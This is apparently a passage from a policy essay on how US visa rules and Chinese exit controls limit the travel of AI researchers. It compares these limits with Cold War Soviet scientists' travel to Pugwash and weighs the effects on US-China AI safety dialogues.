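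*Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) suspended the entry of Chinese students and research scholars on F and J visas, except undergraduates, if they have ties to an entity that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy". The proclamation defines this as acquiring foreign technology and diverting it to strengthen the Chinese military. Applicants have such ties if they currently receive funding from the entity, or if they work, study or do research there or did so in the past. The suspension applies even if they have done nothing wrong. The proclamation exempts American permanent residents, people whose entry is in the national interest, and those whose field would not help the strategy.

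Applicants can't easily tell whether the proclamation covers them, because the government has not published its list of entities or of exempt fields, though a State Department fact sheet names AI as a covered field. The entities most likely to be listed are seven universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Someone with a first degree from Beihang who has since worked only on AI safety at a civilian university could therefore be ineligible for a J visa twenty years later. Former employers may matter too. In June 2026 the Pentagon put the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu on its list of "Chinese military companies". Alibaba develops Qwen, one of the main Chinese families of AI models. *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* (2026), a lawyer's analysis, warns that ties to listed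 companies may lead to refusals under the proclamation.

The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation by 8 September 2020, a spokeswoman said (The Express Tribune, 2020). It refused 1,964 in the 2021 fiscal year. *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (Zhu, 2021) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, about a fifth of new Chinese enrolments in American graduate programmes in science and engineering. The estimate and the refusal count measure different things, because students who expect a refusal may never apply. The proclamation also affects people partway through their research. The PIE News describes a fifth-year doctoral student working on AI in transport who visited her family in China and could not get a visa to return.

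A visa only allows its holder to travel to an American airport and ask to come in. In April 2026, according to the Chinese government, border officers in Seattle questioned about 20 Chinese scholars travelling to an academic conference with valid visas and refused them entry. Associated Press' *China urges travelers to avoid Seattle airport* (2026) reports that Beijing then advised its citizens to avoid the airport. Caixin Global's *The absurd reality of rejecting foreign scholars at the border* (2026) notes that nobody has specified where the 20 were going, so it is unclear whether any of them worked on AI. Earlier complaints did involve AI. According to Fortune (2024), China's ambassador said in January 2024 that officers had turned back dozens of students with valid visas in the previous few months. An account on Fudan University's website counts more than 30 students in computer-related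 fields, including AI, who had faced questioning or deportation. All these numbers come from Chinese officials and academics, who have an interest in publicising such cases.

### After the announcement of May 2025

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas and scrutinise future applications from China more closely (Wu, *US to revoke visas for Chinese students*, 2025). That month the State Department also suspended student visa interviews (Wu, *Concerns expressed over US-China education ties*, 2025). On 18 June it announced a stricter vetting procedure (AACRAO, 2025), which required applicants for F and J visas to make their social media profiles public.

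The threat to revoke visas had less effect than first seemed likely. Larkin's *Escalate or Stabilize?* treats it as one of several measures Washington took when a trade truce reached in Geneva began to fail. After negotiators met in London in June, the United States withdrew or eased most of those measures and said Chinese students were welcome. American officials had used technical visits in a similar way during the Cold War, withholding approval to get something else they wanted.

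Enrolment figures do not suggest a mass expulsion either. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026) counts 254,458 Chinese students in the 2025-26 academic year, 4 per cent fewer than the year before. Of these, 114,043 were graduate students, and another 61,545 had finished their courses and were working in the United States under the Optional Practical Training scheme. The total has fallen for six years running, by nearly a third from a peak of about 373,000, according to Chinaqw, a Chinese news site for the diaspora. Universities blame visa policy along with rising costs and competition from other countries, so the visa rules probably account for only part of the decline.

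In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it would limit student and exchange visitors to four years at a time, instead of letting them stay until they finished their studies. Many doctorates take longer than four years. A Chinese student planning a computer science doctorate told Chen (2026), in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, that the change left him with a dilemma. Beijing reserved the right to respond in kind. A federal judge blocked the rule on 14 September, before it took effect, and the University at Buffalo told students in *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause* (2026) that their status had not changed. On 16 November the judge struck the rule down as "arbitrary" and "capricious", Chinaqw reported, citing Agence France-Presse. The administration has appealed. It has also proposed that universities pay $70,000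 for each student's first application for practical training, which would make it much harder for Chinese graduates to move from an American university to an American AI company.

For now, Chinese AI researchers apply for visas under rules much like those of 2020, with social media vetting added for students and exchange visitors.

### When the visitor belongs to a channel

A channel of communication depends on the same people coming back. From 2014, Chinese visitors could get business visas valid for ten years and any number of trips, but in 2019 the United States began cancelling some of them. According to NPR, one belonged to Wang Wen, who runs a university think tank in Beijing and used to fly to America every few months. The embassy cancelled his visa by email without giving a reason. It told him he could apply for a single-entry visa if he listed his travel over the previous 15 years,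 but he decided not to apply.

Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, regularly took part in Track II dialogues. *FBI Bars Some China Scholars From Visiting the U.S. Over Spying Fears* (Perlez, 2019) reports that FBI agents stopped him at the boarding gate in Los Angeles as he was about to fly home. He too lost his ten-year visa. American officials suspected that scholars like him were gathering intelligence or spreading influence for the Chinese state. Jerome Cohen, an American scholar of Chinese law who had met Zhu at such dialogues, told NPR that Zhu was valuable because the Chinese foreign ministry and military valued him. The same connections that allow a participant to deliver a proposal to Chinese officials also give the FBI reason to watch him.

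China can do the same with less publicity. Michael Pillsbury, an American defence scholar who had advised Trump and favoured a harder line on visas, missed a Beijing conference in 2019 because the Chinese foreign ministry never answered his visa application.

Wang, Zhu and Pillsbury were foreign policy experts, and at least one AI group has fared better. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026. The group also held meetings in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. The Americans wanted to know whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States did too. Maxwell does not give the delegates' nationalities,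 and anyone without a Chinese passport would have faced fewer checks. Still, the visit shows that working for a Beijing organisation does not in itself keep someone out of a leading American AI company.

### How the United States screened Soviet visitors

American visa law was stricter toward Soviet scientists in the 1950s than it is toward Chinese scientists today. The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952, known as the McCarran-Walter Act, barred anyone who belonged or had belonged to a communist party, which included many senior Soviet scientists. It could also exclude Westerners. In 1954 the American consulate in London refused a visa to the British physicist Paul Dirac, a Nobel laureate who had often visited the Soviet Union. The act also required most foreign visitors to give their fingerprints. The Soviet government considered this an insult and refused to send delegations while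 the requirement applied to them. In September 1957 Congress allowed officials to waive it, a month before the talks that produced the Lacy-Zarubin exchange agreement.

Despite the bar on communists, the attorney general could admit someone temporarily if the State Department recommended it, and officials came to do this routinely for exchange visitors. Congress dropped the bar for temporary visitors in 1990. But party membership can still make travel harder. In December 2020 the State Department limited visitor visas for members of the Chinese Communist Party and their immediate families to one month and a single entry. These visas could previously last up to ten years. A party member who takes part in a dialogue would need a new visa for each meeting in America.

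Because a waiver was available, the decision depended on the individual. After the Soviet side nominated a scientist, the State Department passed the file to the intelligence committee that monitored the exchanges. The department could then accept the nominee, refuse him or accept him on conditions, such as a different host university, a narrower topic or an itinerary without visits to industry.

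Universities did not always cooperate. In 1982 Nikolai Umnov, a Soviet robotics specialist, was due to visit Stanford under the academy exchange. The State Department wanted the university to limit the research he saw and keep him away from industry, and Stanford objected to policing a guest. Chinese visitors sometimes faced the same treatment. In 1981 a State Department official asked the University of Minnesota to restrict the work of Qi Yulu, a Chinese exchange student in computer science, and to report any trips he made to industrial or research sites. The university's president refused. These conditions were intrusive and hard to enforce, but they gave officials an alternative to either allowing an unrestricted visit or blocking it.

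In January 1955 the United States also closed about 27 per cent of its territory to Soviet citizens, in response to the Soviet Union's closure of large parts of its own territory to foreigners. It set the size of the closed area as much to match the Soviet restrictions as to protect secrets. Either government could then use access to a closed city in bargaining, by making an exception for one visitor and expecting an exception in return.

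Governments bargained over people in the same way. The exchanges were based on equal numbers, but in the university exchange the Soviet Union mostly nominated scientists and engineers, while the Americans mostly nominated historians and students of literature. If Washington refused a Soviet engineer, Moscow could refuse an American historian who had nothing to do with the dispute. This was unfair to the historian, but it meant that a government that refused a visitor risked having its own nominee refused, and it gave American universities a reason to argue for letting Soviet scientists in.

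### Small lists and large populations

At its peak in the mid-1970s, the academy exchange brought 167 person-months of Soviet visitors a year, or about fourteen scientists in the country at any one time. Officials could read every file, ask a physicist how the research might be used and telephone the host. They cannot do that for a quarter of a million Chinese students, so Proclamation 10043 relies on categories, mainly the institution where someone has studied or worked. These categories are a poor guide to the risk an individual poses. The proclamation can exclude a Beihang graduate who studies how to make AI systems refuse dangerous requests, and may not stop a graduate of another university who intends to copy a chip design.

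No agreement protects today's visitors either. A ministry or an academy backed each Soviet nominee, and the American academy could take up his case with the State Department because its own programme depended on the outcome. A Chinese scholar usually applies alone, and Washington loses nothing specific by refusing. Beijing could not match refusals one for one, because only about 800 Americans were studying in China in early 2024, by the American ambassador's count, and it would run out of students to refuse almost at once. It is more likely to retaliate against other people, such as Pillsbury.

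Although Chinese visitors are treated more roughly than Soviet visitors were, far more of them get in. A Chinese doctoral student can spend five years in an American AI laboratory, learn how its members think and co-author a dozen papers with them, which the Soviet exchanges almost never allowed. Many of the people best able to revise a technical proposal for both countries come from this group, so the decline in its numbers weakens the dialogue channels even if every participant gets a visa without trouble.

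### Meeting somewhere else

Scientists who cannot enter the United States can meet Americans in another country. The first two Pugwash conferences took place in Canada, and later ones met in Austria and Moscow before the first conference in the United States in 1961. Cohen told NPR that in 1970 and 1971 he used to go to Ottawa to talk to the new Chinese ambassador there, because neither man could visit the other's country. The International Dialogues on AI Safety also held their first four meetings outside the United States, at Ditchley in England and in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

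Meeting in a third country avoids the need for an American visa, but American law still applies. An engineer who describes controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in Venice is exporting it just as she would be in Boston. The organisers may also apply American rules abroad. NeurIPS chose Sydney for its 2026 meeting, but the foundation that runs it is in San Diego. The Wire China reports that NeurIPS briefly announced a ban on papers from institutions under American sanctions, and that Chinese scientific bodies withdrew travel funding in protest. The host country may also refuse visas, as Canada did to a number of African AI researchers who wanted to attend NeurIPS in 2018 and 2019. Chinese scientists may also need permission from home to attend.

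A meeting in a third country cannot easily offer the same access to a company's technical staff as a visit to its office. Concordia's staff could speak to OpenAI's technical employees because they went to OpenAI's office. A company might send two people to a meeting in Venice, and they might not include the engineer who knows why a test fails.

Proclamation 10043 exempts travel protected by the agreement under which the United States hosts the United Nations. That agreement covers people whom the UN invites to its New York headquarters on official business. The exemption could therefore admit Chinese scientists whom the proclamation would otherwise exclude for an AI meeting held by the UN itself, but not for a private event nearby.

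Video calls require no visa and often work well for revising a draft, but export rules apply to them just as they do to a conversation abroad. Participants also cannot know who else is listening or recording, which matters in a Track II dialogue, where people need to be able to say that their own government is wrong. Beijing is 15 or 16 hours ahead of California, so calls usually fall early or late in the day for someone.

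Some knowledge is hard to pass on by video or in print. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, a Channel NewsAsia report, Li, an analyst at Singapore's RSIS (2026), expects elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder, and says that "what stops moving is the tacit layer". The sociologist Harry Collins studied an example from physics. Soviet scientists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion, and reported extraordinarily good results. For about twenty years Western laboratories could not match them, and some doubted the numbers. A group in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after members of the two teams had spent time in each other's laboratories. The published papers were true but left out small details of technique that the Russians hardly noticed they were using. An AI evaluation is easier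 to copy, since much of it is software, but its results can also depend on how skilfully the testers question the model and how they judge borderline answers.

### What a refused visa costs a proposal

Visa rules hardly affect whether a Chinese researcher can make a proposal, because she can publish it or ask a colleague to present it. They do slow revision of the proposal, particularly when a participant needs a new visa for each meeting, though researchers can do some of that work by exchanging drafts and holding calls.

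Visa restrictions affect joint testing most. A scientist who comes for several months to run experiments in an American laboratory will usually need a J visa and is therefore subject to the proclamation, which does not apply to visitors on B-1 visas. The partners could move the work to a third country, but they would need a host with enough computing power and the right equipment. This would be fairly simple for tests of an openly published model, but much harder for a method that depends on an American company's own data centre.

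Visa restrictions affect delivery less directly, because a Chinese expert needs no American visa to talk to Chinese officials in Beijing. But he will make a better case for a proposal if he was present when the two sides argued about it, and American officials have been most willing to keep out the experts with influence in Beijing.

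## Permission from the other state: Soviet sanction and Chinese exit approval

Even with an American visa, every Soviet scientist needed exit permission from his own government for each trip abroad, and some Chinese AI researchers reportedly need it now. Such control keeps people away from meetings, but it can also make the meetings a better channel between governments. Officials are more likely to listen to returning participants if the state approved the meeting and chose who attended. Soviet participants in arms control talks usually had this kind of official approval, but it is less clear whether their Chinese counterparts in AI have it.

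### How a Soviet scientist went abroad

Pugwash invited scientists as individuals, and according to Scientific Russia, a Russian science news site, they never claim to represent a country. But the presidium, or governing body, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences put together a delegation and sought the approval of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Foreign hosts who invited one Soviet scientist sometimes received another instead.

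Each traveller also needed personal clearance, under rules that were a state secret. Zhores Medvedev, a biochemist who headed a laboratory in Obninsk, south-west of Moscow, had received many foreign invitations. He worked out the rules from what happened to his own applications and those of other scientists he knew. His account circulated in typescript and came out in the West in 1971 as *The Medvedev Papers*. A review that year in The New York Review of Books sets out the steps he found:

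1. The applicant filled in questionnaires about his whole life, his relatives and the planned trip, and attached marriage and birth certificates.
2. He obtained a character reference vouching for his politics and morals. His superiors at work, the local party bureau and the district party bureau all had to endorse it.
3. The Central Committee department responsible for his field endorsed the application.
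4. The Central Committee's Exit Commission checked his record with the KGB, the security service.
5. The Foreign Ministry prepared a passport.
6. A Central Committee employee in Moscow told him in person how to behave abroad, just before he collected his documents and left.

A Soviet scientist had to start the approval process again for each trip, and officials could refuse him at the last moment. The day before a Georgian professor was due to leave for a conference, Medvedev watched officials tell him that he would not get his papers. The professor stumbled out, and the officials laughed.

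Scientists who did travel had to write a report when they returned, describing whom they had met and what they had learned. The authorities usually kept a traveller's family at home, which gave him a reason to come back. Sergei Polikanov, a physicist at the nuclear research centre in Dubna, protested in the late 1970s when the authorities would not let his wife and daughter join him for a research stay at CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva. *Right to Leave, September 1977-November 1978*, a chapter from the underground human rights journal *A Chronicle of Current Events*, records that in early 1978 his institute then cancelled his lectures, made his graduate students give him up as their supervisor and forbade him to go even to Moscow without written permission. The party expelled him that February.

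Medvedev fared worse at first. He lost his laboratory, and the police later put him in a psychiatric hospital, where he stayed until prominent scientists and writers protested. In 1973 he got permission to spend a year doing research in London. While he was there, the Soviet government took away his citizenship.

Soviet scientists who could not travel could not rely on the post either. Medvedev sent the same letters abroad from different cities, in different handwriting and with different return addresses, and censors stopped them every time. To find out how much mail they opened, he sealed some envelopes with a glue that steam could not loosen, so that censors had to tear them open. He concluded that they opened every letter crossing the border. Censors also removed articles from about 500 foreign scientific journals, which most Soviet subscribers received as photographic copies about six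 months late. A Chinese researcher who cannot travel today can still publish online and read an American paper on the day it appears. Losing a trip therefore harms an AI channel less than it harmed Pugwash, at least while the researchers are discussing published work.

### What sanction gave a delegation

The first Soviet delegation to Pugwash, in 1957, consisted of three scientists and an official. Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist, was the academy's chief scientific secretary and therefore one of its most powerful administrators. Dmitry Skobeltsyn was a physicist who had advised Soviet diplomats at the United Nations on atomic energy, and Aleksandr Kuzin studied the biological effects of radiation. The official, Vladimir Pavlichenko, came from the staff of the academy's presidium, and many Western participants suspected him of working for the KGB.

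Topchiev could get a paper to the party leadership, and so could Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash committee after him. An American organiser choosing delegates for their expertise alone would probably have picked a different group. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista explains why this access mattered so much in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history of how Western and Soviet scientists and activists influenced Soviet security policy. American scientists could take an idea to Congress, the press or a friendly government department, but opponents could use the same routes to block it. Soviet scientists had few ways to reach decision-makers, but if the leader accepted an idea, he could adopt it quickly without persuading a legislature.

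Evangelista also used the Moscow archives of the academy, the Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry to learn about Pugwash's effect on Soviet policy, as he recalls in an essay for ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security. Those files contain a good deal about Pugwash partly because Soviet delegates had to seek approval and report back. This requirement helped the party watch its scientists, but it also gave the scientists a regular opportunity to tell officials what the Americans were thinking.

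### What it cost

In return, the party expected delegates to promote its positions. Petrova (2025) finds that the academy's presidium and the party both supervised the Soviet participants in the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. The delegation's arguments matched the guidelines it had received, above all on general and complete disarmament and an end to nuclear tests. Complete disarmament was more a slogan than a technical proposal, because it gave engineers nothing specific to check. A test ban could become a technical proposal only if scientists discussed how each side would detect cheating, and delegates with fixed instructions had limited freedom to do that.

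The party also used the conference for propaganda. Petrova describes it as a way to show influential foreigners that the Soviet Union had peaceful intentions, in the hope that they would say so at home. The central Soviet newspapers gave it modest coverage, mostly about the arrival of the American industrialist Cyrus Eaton and participants' praise for Soviet successes in space. The Moscow meeting nonetheless put Soviet scientists in touch with Americans including Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, who joined President Kennedy's White House staff a few weeks later.

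Exit control also kept some of the best-qualified people away. Andrei Sakharov, who did more than anyone to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, did not go abroad until 1988. Lev Landau, whose group did calculations for the bomb, never left the country after 1934. Igor Tamm, who had led the early theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb, did attend Pugwash meetings. But Western scientists could not choose which Soviet weapons experts they met, and often could not tell how much a delegate knew.

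### Were the delegates independent?

Critics on both sides thought that the Soviet scientists at Pugwash did not act independently of their government. In 1961 the staff of the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published an analysis that portrayed them as agents of Soviet policy. Sakharov, who wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and again from exile in Gorky in 1982, made a similar complaint. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a paper given at a history of science meeting in 2026, quotes the 1982 letter, which called Soviet delegates "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine." Sakharov believed that this made Pugwash less useful for dealing with security problems.

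The second letter was meant for an anniversary meeting in Canada but never got there, and reached the West only months later. Sakharov understood Soviet weapons far better than most of the delegates did, but he had lost his government's approval and could not deliver even a complaint about Pugwash, let alone a technical proposal.

Historians with access to Soviet records give a more complicated account of the Soviet participants. Fabian Lüscher's *Party, Peers, Publicity*, a chapter on the years 1955 to 1960 in a volume edited by Kraft and Sachse, describes their "overlapping loyalties". They answered to the party but also cared what other scientists thought of them. Evangelista goes further, arguing that some came to agree with American colleagues on particular questions and then lobbied for those views in Moscow.

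Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. Sakharov wrote his second letter after the invasion of Afghanistan and the crackdown in Poland, when relations were at their worst for twenty years, so it may describe 1982 better than 1962. The reports in the party archives come from delegates who had reason to make their trips sound worthwhile. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Petrova and Sakharov mainly describe what delegates could say at a meeting, where they had little freedom. Evangelista's archival evidence mainly covers what delegates did afterwards, when some could be quite persuasive in private talks with their own officials.

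For technical proposals, what a delegate does at home matters more than what he says at meetings. An American who wanted the Soviet Union to adopt a safety device needed a Soviet delegate who would understand the idea and argue for it in Moscow, even if that delegate never criticised his government in public. The lack of freedom at meetings still did harm, because a delegate who could not admit a flaw in Soviet equipment could not help correct a proposal that overlooked it.

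### China's published exit rules

Most Chinese citizens with a passport can travel abroad without asking anyone, which was never true of Soviet citizens. The exceptions come from several laws. The newest is the State Council's regulation on exit and entry, which Premier Li Qiang signed and which took effect on 15 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Much of its text deals with tourist safety, visa fraud and travel agents, but Article 4 is the part that matters most for AI researchers. In the translation by the newsletter Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it sets out three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving:

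- The police have detained the person for crossing the border illegally or obtaining travel documents by fraud. The ban lasts from six months to three years.
- The person has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. This ban also lasts from six months to three years, starting from the person's return.
- The person has violated export control or technology import and export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The Commerce Ministry and other State Council departments can impose this ban, and Article 4 sets no limit on how long it lasts.

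Article 6 normally requires officials to tell the person in writing why they have imposed a ban and how to challenge it. They can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher under investigation might therefore learn of a ban only at the airport. Article 3 lets immigration officers question travellers about their reasons for leaving and ask for documents and electronic data. It also makes anyone who issues a letter of invitation responsible for its accuracy, so dialogue organisers need to describe the meeting carefully.

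China's immigration administration says the regulation will not affect ordinary travel, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026). The article also cites an unnamed professor at China People's Police University, who says the technology ban does not target academic exchange because it applies only when there is both a violation and a possible danger to security. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, similarly conclude that the regulation creates no new system of exit approval, and that officials may not stop someone from leaving merely because of their job or employer.

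Other observers worry about how much the terms could cover. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the government can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily, and that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only once there are cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). By 6 November, a columnist for the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) had found no implementing rules or reported cases. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) objects to bans based on conduct abroad, because Chinese embassies can verify the conduct and a provincial government can then impose the ban. A scholar who says something unwelcome at a conference in Europe may therefore have to consider how the embassy will describe it.

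Global Times also argues that other countries restrict their citizens' travel, which is true of the United States. American regulations let the State Department refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad would seriously damage national security. In 1952, because of his politics, the department refused a passport to the chemist Linus Pauling, who wanted to attend a scientific meeting in London. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the department had no authority to refuse passports because of beliefs or associations. The American restrictions now discussed in AI work mostly let people travel but limit what they may take or disclose abroad.

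### When does a conversation break Chinese export rules?

The technology ban applies only to someone who has broken another rule, so a Chinese engineer needs to know what those rules forbid. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data as well as goods. Its definition of an export includes a Chinese citizen providing a controlled item to a foreign person, which resembles the American "deemed export". A more detailed regulation on dual-use items, translated in CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), has applied since 1 December 2024. China also has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In 2020 the government added some AI techniques to it, including speech technologies and systems that recommend content to individual users.

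Song and Guan advise technology companies to assess for themselves whether "oral communications", remote access or a laptop could count as a transfer of controlled technology. They also recommend keeping written records and setting clear limits before trips on what staff may discuss, especially for people in AI, chips and several other fields. A Chinese engineer at a workshop in Venice therefore faces much the same uncertainty as her American colleague. Both may face prosecution if they break export law, but Chinese officials can also stop the Chinese engineer from attending the next meeting without first taking her to court.

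Under the version of the secrecy law that took effect in May 2024, people in posts with access to state secrets need approval before they leave China, and the restriction continues for a period after they change jobs. This is the published law closest to the Soviet system, although it covers designated posts rather than a whole profession. Some people at private companies hold such posts. An executive at a Chinese AI chip company told Sing Tao Daily (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, that he and other staff with access to secrets had been under exit restrictions for several years, and that even a trip to Hong Kong required strict approval.

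### What Bloomberg has reported about private companies

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Chinese government agencies had begun to require advance approval for foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). The restrictions reportedly depend on how strategically important a person's work is. According to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, they affect some founders, researchers and executives, but the sources did not specify how many people or which jobs. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies have asked senior researchers to hand in their passports, a practice it traces to DeepSeek.

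On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the restrictions now extended to some families. According to a summary on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies need permission for even a short trip, and two sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about this. Officials reportedly plan to add more people over time. The Taiwanese site Newtalk notes that Bloomberg did not describe a complete travel ban, and that it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone under restriction. The executive who spoke to Sing Tao said his wife and children could still travel freely and his children could study abroad.

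These reports are plausible, but they rest on less evidence than the number of articles suggests. Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that the agency could not immediately verify the May report, and most of the other coverage repeats Bloomberg. The Sing Tao interview offers partly independent support, though it concerns a chip company and older restrictions. Earlier reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* also supports the claims. It said in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and that those who went had to report their plans beforehand and describe afterwards whom they had met.

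The policy would also fit China's long-standing limits on travel by nuclear scientists, senior researchers at public institutions and heads of state-owned companies, which Tom's Hardware describes in *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. Bloomberg links the more recent concern about private companies to Meta's attempt to buy the AI company Manus.

If the reports are accurate, the approval system is not based on the September regulation. Article 4 allows bans on people who have broken a rule, while Bloomberg describes prior approval for people who have done nothing wrong. The system's legal basis could be the secrecy law, the companies' internal rules or an unpublished instruction. Song and Guan distinguish between an employer's refusal to approve a trip, which is an internal matter, and a formal ban that border officers enforce. An engineer whose employer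 has refused permission might in theory be free to leave, but she would still have difficulty doing so if the employer also has her passport.

The Chinese system therefore most resembles the Soviet one where there is the least public evidence. Medvedev had to infer the Soviet rules from individual cases, much as outsiders now do with the reported approvals for AI staff. The family restrictions, if Bloomberg is right, also resemble those Polikanov protested against. But they apply to a small number of people in two industries, whereas the Soviet rules applied to everyone.

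### Do Chinese AI experts speak with official backing?

A Soviet scientist's presence at Pugwash proved that the party had approved the trip. Attendance at an AI dialogue is weaker evidence of official approval for a Chinese professor, because most people in China can travel without the government taking an interest. Outsiders have to look for other signs of it, such as where participants work, what advice they give the government and whether officials have endorsed the dialogue.

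Most of the institutions belong to the state. The Chinese partner in the Brookings dialogue, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), is part of Tsinghua University, which is public. CISS's founding chair, Fu Ying, was a vice-minister of foreign affairs. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 newsletter from AI Safety in China, also quotes scholars from Fudan University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. The last is widely known for its ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. According to the newsletter, such experts' views are not official policy but help to shape the domestic debate.

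Nearly all Chinese universities are public, so working at one does not make a professor a government spokesman. Advisory posts are better evidence of a connection to the government. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, chairs an expert committee on AI governance that the Ministry of Science and Technology set up in 2019. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and another participant in the dialogues, is a member of the committee. Both men can put proposals to officials in the course of their normal work, but their advisory posts give them no power to make a ministry act.

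Official endorsement of the dialogues is limited and mostly indirect. Public institutions in China generally need approval to host international conferences, so the dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai were probably at least permitted. After the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had met the scientists, and took this as a sign of tacit approval. That June, Xi Jinping praised the teaching and research of Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who leads the Chinese side, in a public letter that did not mention the dialogues. No published Chinese document is comparable to the Central Committee's written approvals of Soviet delegations, though outsiders could not see those at the time either.

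In the May newsletter, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, calls a sweeping US-China agreement on AI unrealistic and recommends narrow work on shared risks, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation. Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes building on the two governments' existing statement about human control of nuclear weapons. Both suggestions stay close to official policy and could lead to technical proposals. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity and warns against using AI security as a general reason to restrict scientific exchange or the movement of talent. Twelve days later, Bloomberg published its first report on travel approvals. Cai's warning applies to China's exit restrictions as well as to American visa rules, whichever government she had in mind.

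This suggests that many Chinese participants have access to officials and permission to talk, which is enough for Track II, but not a mandate to negotiate. The intergovernmental AI dialogue that the two presidents agreed to in May 2026 may change their position, because experts can now cite Xi's decision when they explain why a technical meeting is worthwhile. CISS already does so in its notice for the comparative report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

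### The science agreement leaves AI out

The two governments also have a formal agreement on scientific cooperation, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed on 31 January 1979, the month the United States and China established diplomatic relations. Agencies on both sides can arrange joint work under the agreement. This gives Chinese scientists at ministries and state institutes an official reason to meet Americans, which they can use to justify a trip to a cautious superior.

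The agreement lapsed in August 2024 while the Biden administration negotiated changes. On 13 December the governments renewed it for five years, backdated to 27 August. The State Department said that the revised agreement covered only basic research and would not support the development of critical and emerging technologies. The White House's list of those technologies, last updated in February 2024, includes artificial intelligence and, under that heading, methods for assessing AI systems and making them safer. American officials therefore have no obvious way to justify joint work on developing AI safety methods under the agreement, although a project in basic mathematics relevant to AI safety might qualify.

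Because the agreement covers work between government agencies, the exclusion does not make private cooperation illegal. But it does deprive AI researchers of the official backing that the academy exchanges gave Soviet visitors. During détente, a 1972 science and technology agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union even led to a joint working group on the use of computers in management. The intergovernmental AI dialogue may eventually give AI scientists similar backing, although it began as a conversation between senior economic officials.

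### Silenced, or chosen to speak?

Suppose a dialogue on AI safety invites two professors and two AI company engineers from Beijing, and only the professors come. The organisers could not tell why from attendance alone. Officials may have barred the engineers from speaking to foreigners at all, or they may have wanted the meeting to succeed and picked the people they trusted to speak for China. The engineers may also have been busy.

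Records of several meetings would help to tell these possibilities apart. Organisers could compare invitations with attendance over time, and ask those who declined for their reasons when asking would not get them into trouble. If company engineers missed meetings on every subject, including the safety of published models, that would suggest officials were silencing them broadly. If the same engineers missed meetings on chip design but attended those on safety tests, officials would seem to be deciding by subject. Replacements are also informative, because a ministry that sends another engineer who knows the problem is treating the meeting more seriously than one that sends a generalist or nobody.

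Participants' actions between meetings are probably better evidence of official backing than who they are. A delegate with real backing can take a question home, consult someone and return with an answer that differs from the published position. A delegate who repeats the same statement at three meetings may only have permission to attend. The clearest sign would be a change in China, such as a technical standard that adopts a test first discussed in a dialogue. Such evidence takes time to appear. Historians learned much of what they know about Soviet delegates from archives that opened after the Soviet Union collapsed.

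The limited evidence so far is consistent with a Chinese policy of deciding who may travel by type of person. China sent a vice-premier to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and Fu Ying and other academics also attended. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was invited but did not go. Concordia AI visited OpenAI in October 2026, a month after the new exit rules took effect. But Concordia does not build frontier models, so its visit is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek's engineers could make the same trip.

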